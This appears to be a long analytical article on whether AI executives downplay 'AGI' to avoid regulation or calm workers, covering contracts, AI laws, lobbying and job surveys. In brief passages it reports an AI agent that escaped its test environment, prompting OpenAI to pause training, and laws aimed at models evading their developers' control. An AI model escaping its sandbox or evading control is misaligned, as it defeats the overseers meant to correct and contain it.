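| Microsoft | Much of what OpenAI knows, through its licence and its own staff at OpenAI | Under the old contracts, loses rights or income if the answer is yes |
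| Expert panel | What the two companies show it | Nothing directly, though the companies never disclosed who would sit on it |
| Court | What lawyers can obtain and explain | Nothing |
| Government evaluators | How models perform in official tests | No payment, but governments may have political reasons to prefer one answer |

None of these judges has both full knowledge and nothing at stake. OpenAI's board before November 2023 was the most serious attempt to create such a judge. It included two policy researchers, and most of its members had no financial stake in the company. But it depended on Altman for information, and when it fired him it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. If the board couldn't trust his account of ordinary business, it could hardly have trusted his account of whether a model was AGI.

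That board also lacked the power to enforce an unpopular decision. It reversed the firing within five days, after hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft. Declaring AGI would have caused at least as sharp a conflict with Microsoft, and the board had no reason to expect a better result.

Microsoft had the opposite problem, since it knew a great deal but had the most to lose. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft's agreements allowed it to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and will later entitle it to one for every ten OpenAI employees. Those employees could probably have judged a new model better than any outsider, but OpenAI would not have accepted their verdict.

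The expert panel that the companies agreed to in October 2025 might have been a reasonable compromise. It never judged a claim, because OpenAI had not declared AGI when they dropped the clause six months later.

A court has no stake in the answer and can make documents public, as happened with the 2019 contract. But courts are slow and decide only the questions they have to. In February 2024, Musk first asked a court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. When a jury gave its verdict on his second lawsuit nearly 27 months later, GPT-4 was long out of date, and the jury decided the case on a filing deadline. Amazon and OpenAI also seem to have been wary of juries. In their contract, both gave up the right to a jury trial and agreed to take disputes to a judge in Delaware.

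Government evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could test models without depending on OpenAI for money. Their work so far has mostly concerned dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, rather than whether a system outperforms people at most paid work. To judge that, they would also need detailed statistics on jobs and wages, and a government decision on how to fill the gaps in the definition. A government might also want to announce that its country had reached AGI first, or might avoid saying that AGI had arrived for fear of frightening voters.

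OpenAI and Microsoft eventually removed the need to judge whether AGI had been reached. Their April 2026 agreement instead set a final year for the payments and capped their total. The stock-market listing in Amazon's contract worked similarly, since anyone can check whether a company's shares are trading.

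## Do companies play AGI down to avoid regulation?

In August 2025, Max Tegmark told Goldman that Altman had called AGI a useless term so that OpenAI could avoid regulation while it kept building stronger systems, rather than out of scientific humility. He argued that companies had worked out that it was wiser to save talk of AGI for private meetings with investors. Tegmark's organisation campaigns for strict rules on AI, so he also has an interest in the question.

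His accusation depends on three claims: that public alarm about AI leads to regulation, that the word "AGI" causes alarm, and that a company which drops the word will therefore face less regulation.

### Does any law depend on the word?

Most major AI laws apply based on the size of the company and the computing power it used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. None depends on whether a company has built AGI or says it has.

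The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A developer has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this category because of its capabilities, which it judges against the most advanced models available rather than against human workers.

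California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definitions in the first federal draft of 2026 largely matched those of the states.

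That draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill's long list of definitions does not include AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Law or bill | Models it covers | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
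| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |

These thresholds are a poor proxy for AGI. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both cover a weak model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither would cover a system trained with 5 × 10²⁵ that outperformed people at most paid work.

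The parts of the FRONTIER Act that do concern capabilities are about harm. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model might do any of these things without being AGI.

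A company's stated ambitions don't affect how it would be regulated either. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on a federal draft, notes that a revenue test would miss Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. It had more than $3 billion of funding but no revenue, so it could have trained a model above the threshold "and wouldn't have to tell a soul". The draft would have required almost nothing of the company, even though its ambition is in its name.

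OpenAI's legal duties did not change when Altman called AGI a useless term or when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but calling AGI a marketing term is not such a statement. Avoiding the word could only affect whether legislators pass a law and how strict they make it.

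In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A ban would have to define superintelligence, and executives would then have a legal reason to be careful with the word, which many of them adopted in place of AGI.

### Does alarm lead to rules?

September 2026 was a good test of whether companies play AGI down to avoid regulation, because there was much to be alarmed about. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, a rating it had given no earlier model. It then reported that its research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive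 self-improvement'*). Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human direction.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But there was no timetable for a vote on the bills from Sanders, Hawley or John Kennedy, and Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counted dozens of other bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow.

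By December the proposals were tougher. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), then a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding safety standards. None of the three has become law, and none would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

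Alarm has led to stricter proposals within weeks, but to no federal law so far. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have good reason to keep legislators calm, so this part of Tegmark's argument holds up fairly well.

Less talk of AGI hasn't prevented regulation, though. In September 2025, a month after Goldman reported that talk of AGI was going out of fashion, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy around the world.

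By then, SB 53's opponents had weakened it more directly. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluding models below the computing threshold. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had the heaviest duties under the earlier version but not under the later one. Arguing over a bill's clauses is a much more reliable way to remove such duties than changing vocabulary on television.

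### Is the word what alarms people?

Some legislators use the term AGI when they call for rules. In September 2026, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel as we hurtle towards AGI". But his more specific reasons for acting did not depend on the term. They included developers losing control of AI agents, warnings from experts and executives, and progress faster than even the laboratories had expected.

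According to LawAI, which studies AI law, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

The terms executives use instead of AGI are no more reassuring. Superintelligence sounds more dangerous, and it is what Sanders wanted to ban. "Powerful AI", Amodei's preferred term, sounds mild, but he uses it in warnings about catastrophe.

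Officials who oppose strict rules have played AI down more bluntly than the companies. David Sacks called AGI "overhyped" in the same month as Altman's CNBC remark, while working for a White House that wanted few rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, though he was dismissing the fears, not the term AGI.

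These officials could oppose regulation openly, so they had little need for a coded way to do it. Their remarks may have helped companies that wanted fewer rules, but they don't show that the companies were speaking for the same reason. The remarks also didn't keep the government away from AI for long. By December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

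### What OpenAI has asked governments for

Altman once asked for stricter rules than any Congress has passed. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", as Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* reports. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He suggested basing the threshold on computing power or on particular abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, so his proposal did not require a definition of AGI.

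That same month, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* gives licences and audits as examples of rules they didn't want applied to weaker systems.

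If strict oversight starts only at superintelligence, a company that places superintelligence years beyond AGI could build and sell AGI without a licence. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman said many of those concerns would arise some time after AGI.

Tegmark's accusation fits this change of threshold better than it fits the complaint that AGI is a useless term. But Altman and his colleagues had already set the threshold at superintelligence in May 2023, when OpenAI was still describing AGI as dangerous, so they didn't need to play AGI down to argue for light rules on less capable systems.

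OpenAI asked for much lighter regulation in 2025 than it had before. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed comparable federal or European agreements. That month, Brockman became one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that it planned to invest more than $400 billion in data centres over three years, the kind of promise that makes governments reluctant to interfere.

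The summer of 2025 fits Tegmark's accusation best, because OpenAI was lobbying against approval rules while its chief executive was disparaging the term AGI.

OpenAI then moved back towards regulation, and it used the term AGI while doing so. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a plan for a federal law, argued that voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough to make "artificial general intelligence" good for everyone. The plan called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. It also called for yearly independent audits and penalties for companies that broke the rules.

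In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and endorsed four California bills. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

| When | What OpenAI or its leaders wanted from governments | What Altman was saying about AGI |
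|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Licences for the most capable models | It is OpenAI's goal, with serious risks |
| 2025 | No approval before release; relief from separate state rules | "Sloppy", "not a super useful term" |
| June and July 2026 | Mandatory tests with no power to block a release | Very close |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | "Irrelevant marketing term" |

If Altman disparaged AGI to avoid regulation, he should have stopped when OpenAI began asking for regulation, but he called AGI an irrelevant marketing term eight days before Lehane's post. He explained his view in the middle of that month, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He agreed that AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but he thought that arguing over whether a system qualifies was "pedantic" and could "make you lose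 the magnitude of what's happening". He also said OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible case that the model was safe.

Altman's explanation is the reverse of Tegmark's. He dismissed the word on the grounds that it distracts people from the danger. That was also convenient to tell a business magazine two weeks after Brockman's "AGI era". But someone trying to keep regulators calm would not have told the magazine's readers that AI had reached a point of "real risk".

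### The calls for standards and limits

OpenAI's proposals grew more ambitious during the autumn. In July, Altman had called for a US-led international forum to set safety standards (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). On September 21, OpenAI published a plan for global standards on AI that helps build its own successors. The standards would cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to report accidents. OpenAI said they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026)). Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council that week.

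On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

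They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave each a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before going below a set score. Like the thresholds in law, this measure doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as AGI.

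Amodei's record throughout this period does not fit Tegmark's theory well. He avoided the term "AGI" before Altman did, but he has kept warning that the technology could be catastrophic, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. If executives rejected the term mainly to avoid regulation, the one who rejected it earliest would be unlikely to support regulation.

### Rules that suit the companies

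Companies that ask for regulation may still be acting in their own interest. OpenAI's blueprint would have let CAISI test models and recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI lacked the staff or computers to meet its deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, on the blog thezvi, notes that the blueprint is unclear about what would happen if tests suggested a model was too dangerous to release.

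The federal law would also have replaced state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the plan as writing the state laws into federal law and then overriding the states. A company would have one set of rules to follow instead of several, and no state could make them stricter. OpenAI's position had softened by September, when Lehane wrote that states should keep acting until Congress did.

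Large companies sometimes welcome rules because small competitors find them harder to afford. Audits and paperwork costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 20% if it earns $100 million. This motive explains little here, because Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. The FRONTIER Act's backers had the same aim. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for sparing start-ups.

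OpenAI has a clearer interest in rules that bind its main rivals. It said in November that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. They did not propose a first limit, anyone to check that laboratories obeyed it, or a penalty for breaking it, so supporting the idea placed no immediate burden on OpenAI. The pause was a greater sacrifice, which makes it better evidence that they meant what they said.

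Anthropic's experience shows that a company can warn about danger and still propose weak rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among legislators. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that under the bill the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already was. He concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won. Other safety advocates were angry too, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

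A company that wants to help write the rules has to persuade legislators that it takes the danger seriously, so it has a reason to talk about powerful AI rather than keep quiet about it. This motive explains OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 better than the one Tegmark suggests, and it doesn't require anyone to avoid the word AGI.

### No document, no witness

Nobody has produced an internal document or a witness connecting a change of wording to regulation. The only internal debate about AGI's definition that Goldman mentions was over whether publishing the "Five Levels" paper would make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. No link to regulation has emerged from the emails and testimony in Musk's lawsuit either.

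Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were openly trying to build systems smarter than any human and that this was dangerous "whatever you call this". He was criticising the companies' goals and didn't accuse anyone of changing their language to avoid regulation.

Tegmark offered no inside information either. The motive is an inference, based mostly on the overlap between Altman's remarks and OpenAI's lobbying in the summer of 2025.

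## Do companies play AGI down to calm workers and the public?

OpenAI defines AGI as a machine that outperforms people at most paid work, and most people who hear that definition work for a living. If "most" refers to jobs, AGI would do the work of more than 100 employees at a typical 200-person company better than they do. It might still be too expensive to replace anyone, but few listeners will consider that.

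Altman's DealBook remark that "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" makes AGI sound less threatening without denying any progress. It suggests that people will keep going to work after AGI arrives. Words such as "tool", "assistant" and "copilot" have a similar effect, because each implies a person who uses the AI and still has a job.

### The work and the worker

Nadella gave the clearest version of this reassurance in his February 2025 interview with Patel. Windows Central's *Microsoft boss Satya Nadella dismisses AGI milestones* quotes him as saying, "Don't conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work." Knowledge work means tasks done mainly with information, such as drafting emails or analysing sales figures. Nadella thought machines could probably do today's knowledge work, but that a worker would still direct "many, many agents". He could therefore accept that AI will do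 most of what office workers do now while denying that office workers will disappear.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves out how many workers a company will need. If one person directing agents can do what five people did before, the role of knowledge worker still exists, but four of the five may need another job. Microsoft also has a financial interest in its customers keeping their employees, since it sells much of its office software at a price per user. Still, its message has not always been reassuring. Suleyman, its AI chief, has predicted that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*.

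In May 2025 Amodei took the opposite line, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)). With an American labour force of about 170 million and unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026, even a 10% rate would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Amodei also said that AI companies and the government had to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. AI executives have rarely accused their industry of calming the public, although Amodei benefits from sounding more candid than his rivals.

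A year later, Amodei sounded much milder. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Anthropic briefing on financial services where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI takes over 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the remaining 10%, which will grow to fill the working day and raise each person's output tenfold. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If a tenth of the work stays manual, output can rise at most tenfold (1 ÷ 0.1).

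Whether people keep their jobs then depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose 100 lawyers draft 1,000 contracts a month and each becomes ten times as productive. If lower prices lead clients to order 10,000 contracts, the firm needs all 100 lawyers. If clients order only 3,000, it needs 30. Amodei appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Demand for contracts might not grow enough to keep all the lawyers employed. Amodei also warned in the same discussion that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

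Amodei and his colleagues soon returned to the warning about job losses. Later that month Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). In June Amodei said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, 2026).

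### Altman on jobs

Altman usually pairs warnings about job losses with reassurance. In 2025 he said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", but added that people had always been good at finding new things to do. That August he said he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history" if he were graduating now, although some classes of jobs would "totally go away" (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*).

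Altman became still more reassuring on May 26, 2026, at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he rejected the idea of a global "jobs apocalypse". In the bank's account, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effects on society and the economy. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong".

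Altman based his reasoning partly on his own experience. He had tried letting AI answer his emails and Slack messages, then gone back to answering them himself because people care about dealing with people. One chief executive's experience is weak evidence about the labour market. Rogelberg calls the Sydney remarks a reversal, but Altman had offered the same reassurance a year earlier, and in Sydney he said the risk was real and might still materialise. The main change was in how fast he expected job losses to come.

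In September, Altman gave Axios two interviews, four days apart, around the release of GPT-6 Astra. In the first he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". In the second he said that with Astra, anyone who wants a company "now has genius-level employees in every area of expertise" (The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*). He gave the example of someone who built software with an earlier model and sold it to 50 people for around $500 a month each.

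That is good news for a person who wants to start a business. It is less welcome to a salaried accountant, because everybody else can now have a genius accountant. Altman's reassurance depends on listeners imagining themselves as employers, but most people are employees.

He was blunter in October, when he told an interviewer from Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of jobs, at least as people do them today. He thought this would take longer than many expect and advised students to try something new (Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

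### How worried are people?

Executives do have a worried public to calm. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found that in every one, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. Several of the same pollsters have also asked about jobs, including Pew Research Center in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Gallup with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University, whose poll The Star covered in *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

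| Survey | When | Adults surveyed | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 | 71% expect AI to mean fewer American jobs over 20 years | 64% in 2024 |
| Gallup and Bentley | May 2026 | 3,270 | 79% say AI will reduce the number of American jobs | 73% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac, in The Star | March 2026 | 1,397 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 56% in April 2025 |

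People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs nationwide. In Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 27% of workers feared that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. In most of its surveys since 2023, Gallup found that workers who use AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as others to be acutely concerned about losing their jobs to it. Frequent users may worry more because they have a clearer idea of what AI can do.

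Altman forecast at DealBook that growth would speed up while life went on much as before. Many people already believe the part about growth but not the reassurance. In a survey of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026, people expected AI to grow the economy but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

Opposition to data centres has risen even faster than worry about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% four months earlier. Playing AGI down would do little to reduce this opposition, because people can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without having any opinion on AGI.

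Companies that use AI have also drawn anger. In the week of Altman's Sydney appearance, the Australian software company WiseTech, which was cutting about a third of its staff, told police about threats of violence against its chief executive (Ground News' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*). Altman's host had itself reversed a decision to replace call-centre staff with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic want customers like these, who have to face their own workers.

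Public worry about AI was growing when executives made some of these remarks, but not others. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely moved for three years. Gallup and Bentley found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026. Altman made the DealBook remark in December 2024 and called AGI a useless term in August 2025, when neither set of surveys showed a growing backlash. By May 2026, when he and Amodei were both sounding milder about jobs, worry about employment had risen sharply.

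### Did the companies change their wording?

In August 2026 Altman complained to the podcaster David Senra that people building AI talked about a 25% chance of destroying the world, or half of all jobs disappearing within a year, and that this "seems really scary". He said the field had not explained the benefits well, or how it could limit the harms (Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). He clearly thinks about how forecasts sound to the public, which makes it more plausible that he chooses milder ones partly for their effect.

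As a remedy, Altman proposed talking more about people having power and freedom. He mocked the usual pitch as a letter beginning "Dear peasants", in which a few rich people hand out cancer cures and entertainment and make all the decisions. But The Next Web reports that The New World found a post on Altman's blog from a year earlier suggesting that ten gigawatts of computing might let AI cure cancer. Amodei, whom some reporters took to be Altman's target, had written that marketing would not repair the industry's reputation. He thought people found the promise to cure cancer deceptive and that what would work was actually curing it.

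OpenAI has people who know how to shape a message, such as Lehane, who was Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential campaign. But its leaders' statements about AGI do not look coordinated. Altman called AGI an irrelevant marketing term on September 1, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era two days later. A company trying to keep workers calm would have stopped one of them, probably Brockman.

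Lichtenberg's article on the May briefing gives two possible reasons for Amodei's milder tone. The evidence may have changed his mind, or his warnings may have become too harmful to Anthropic while it was in a legal fight with the Pentagon and dealing with difficult regulators. His return to alarm in June counts against the second explanation, unless that harm had ended within a month. Money is another possible reason, since Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of about $1 trillion. But Anthropic still wanted to go public when Amodei began warning again.

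### Near for investors, mild for the public

Altman forecast at DealBook that AGI would come sooner than people think and that it would matter much less. The first claim could please investors and the second could please workers.

But investors also need AGI to matter, or customers won't pay much for it. Suppose a firm has a wage bill of $10 million and AI can take over 40% of the work. If the firm cuts staff to match, it can save up to $4 million and will pay less than that for the AI. If it keeps everyone, the AI is worth only as much as the extra work they produce. "Near but mild" appeals to investors who expect customers to want much more output, which is the Jevons argument again, but it would be bad news to those who expect the revenue to come from replacing staff.

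If executives were telling investors that AGI is near and the public that it will be mild, mass audiences should hear the gentlest forecasts.

| When | Speaker | Audience | What they heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Readers of Axios | Half of entry-level office jobs could go |
| July 2025 | Altman | A popular comedian's podcast | Agreement with most of the host's fears about AI |
| December 2025 | Altman | Late-night television | Worry about the pace of change, with new jobs to come |
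| May 5, 2026 | Amodei | Press briefing on financial services | Automation multiplies what people can do |
| May 26, 2026 | Altman | Bank conference in Sydney | No jobs apocalypse |
| October 2026 | Altman | Stanford's business school | AI will do "wide swaths" of today's jobs |

The pattern is closer to the reverse, with more worry voiced to the public and milder forecasts given to businesses. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, Altman agreed with almost all of the host's doubts, in an exchange that Fortune (2025) compared to "staring into the void". He told Jimmy Fallon's television audience that he worried about getting the introduction of AI wrong (Fortune, 2025). The two mildest forecasts came at events for banks. The Stanford interview and Altman's appearance before Amazon's cloud customers on December 1, 2026, where he suggested that people might not be ready for what comes next in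 AI (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*), are exceptions. Six occasions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that executives have more reason to reassure the employers who buy AI than the public at large.

The Next Web interprets Altman's two September interviews as OpenAI's attempt to manage two audiences. In its reading, the optimistic interview was for voters who had turned against AI, and the "sobering" one made OpenAI look responsible to Washington, because a company that warns about its own products is harder to legislate against. But Altman gave both interviews to the same Axios reporter within a week, so the same readers could see both. Axios disclosed that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

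Altman came closest to saying in a single message that AGI was near and its effects would be mild in July 2026. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that he told the *Relentless* podcast that humanity was already in the singularity, but that there would be no single turning point. He also said that the four-hour working week had never arrived and that people would be busier still in a world with superintelligence. This would be unlikely to calm anyone hoping for less work, but it does tell people that they will still have something to do.

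### Is the reassurance accurate?

Reassurance can deceive when the speaker does not believe it, or when the speaker picks true facts that leave a false impression. Labour statistics can show whether the facts Altman relies on are right, but not what he believes.

When Sam Altman said in May 2026 that AI had eliminated fewer office jobs than he had feared, the data supported him. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effect on American work, had found that through March neither the mix of occupations nor the length of unemployment had changed meaningfully for workers in jobs highly exposed to AI (The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*). In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, compared with workers in less exposed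 jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory's finding is more credible because he was contradicting his own chief executive's forecast.

Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those that gave AI as a reason. The cuts equal less than 0.1% of the American labour force. In February Altman accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The claim suits someone who sells AI, but he also expected the real effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years (Fortune).

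A survey of 1,250 employed adults found that about 3% had lost work because of AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into jobs created by AI and 9% had won promotions linked to it (Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026)). The true share of losses is probably higher, because the survey left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

The reassurance is weakest for people starting their careers. McCrory found that hiring of young workers had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI. Unemployment figures by occupation can miss this. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one aren't counted under any occupation. The figures could therefore show no rise in unemployment among exposed workers even while graduates struggle to find a first job. In Pew's survey, the share of adults under 30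 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, a bigger increase than in any older group.

These findings also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and they describe the effects of models that OpenAI did not call AGI at the time. They support the statement that AI had not yet wiped out office work, but they provide very little evidence about what would happen once a system could outperform people at most paid work, the situation Altman was forecasting at DealBook. An executive who used the calm labour market of early 2026 as proof that AGI's effects will be mild would be misleading people, even if every figure were correct.

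Altman did this to some extent in Sydney, when he went from describing jobs that AI had not eliminated to predicting that there would be no jobs apocalypse. But he also said he might be wrong, and in October he predicted that AI would take over large parts of today's work. The Sydney headline would have left people too comfortable only if they had not followed what he said during the rest of the year.

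## Could the executives simply be right about the term?

An executive may have a motive for calling AGI a poorly defined term and still be correct. Researchers have been defining AGI for almost thirty years, and some publicly available models count as AGI under some of their definitions but not others.

### Thirty years of definitions

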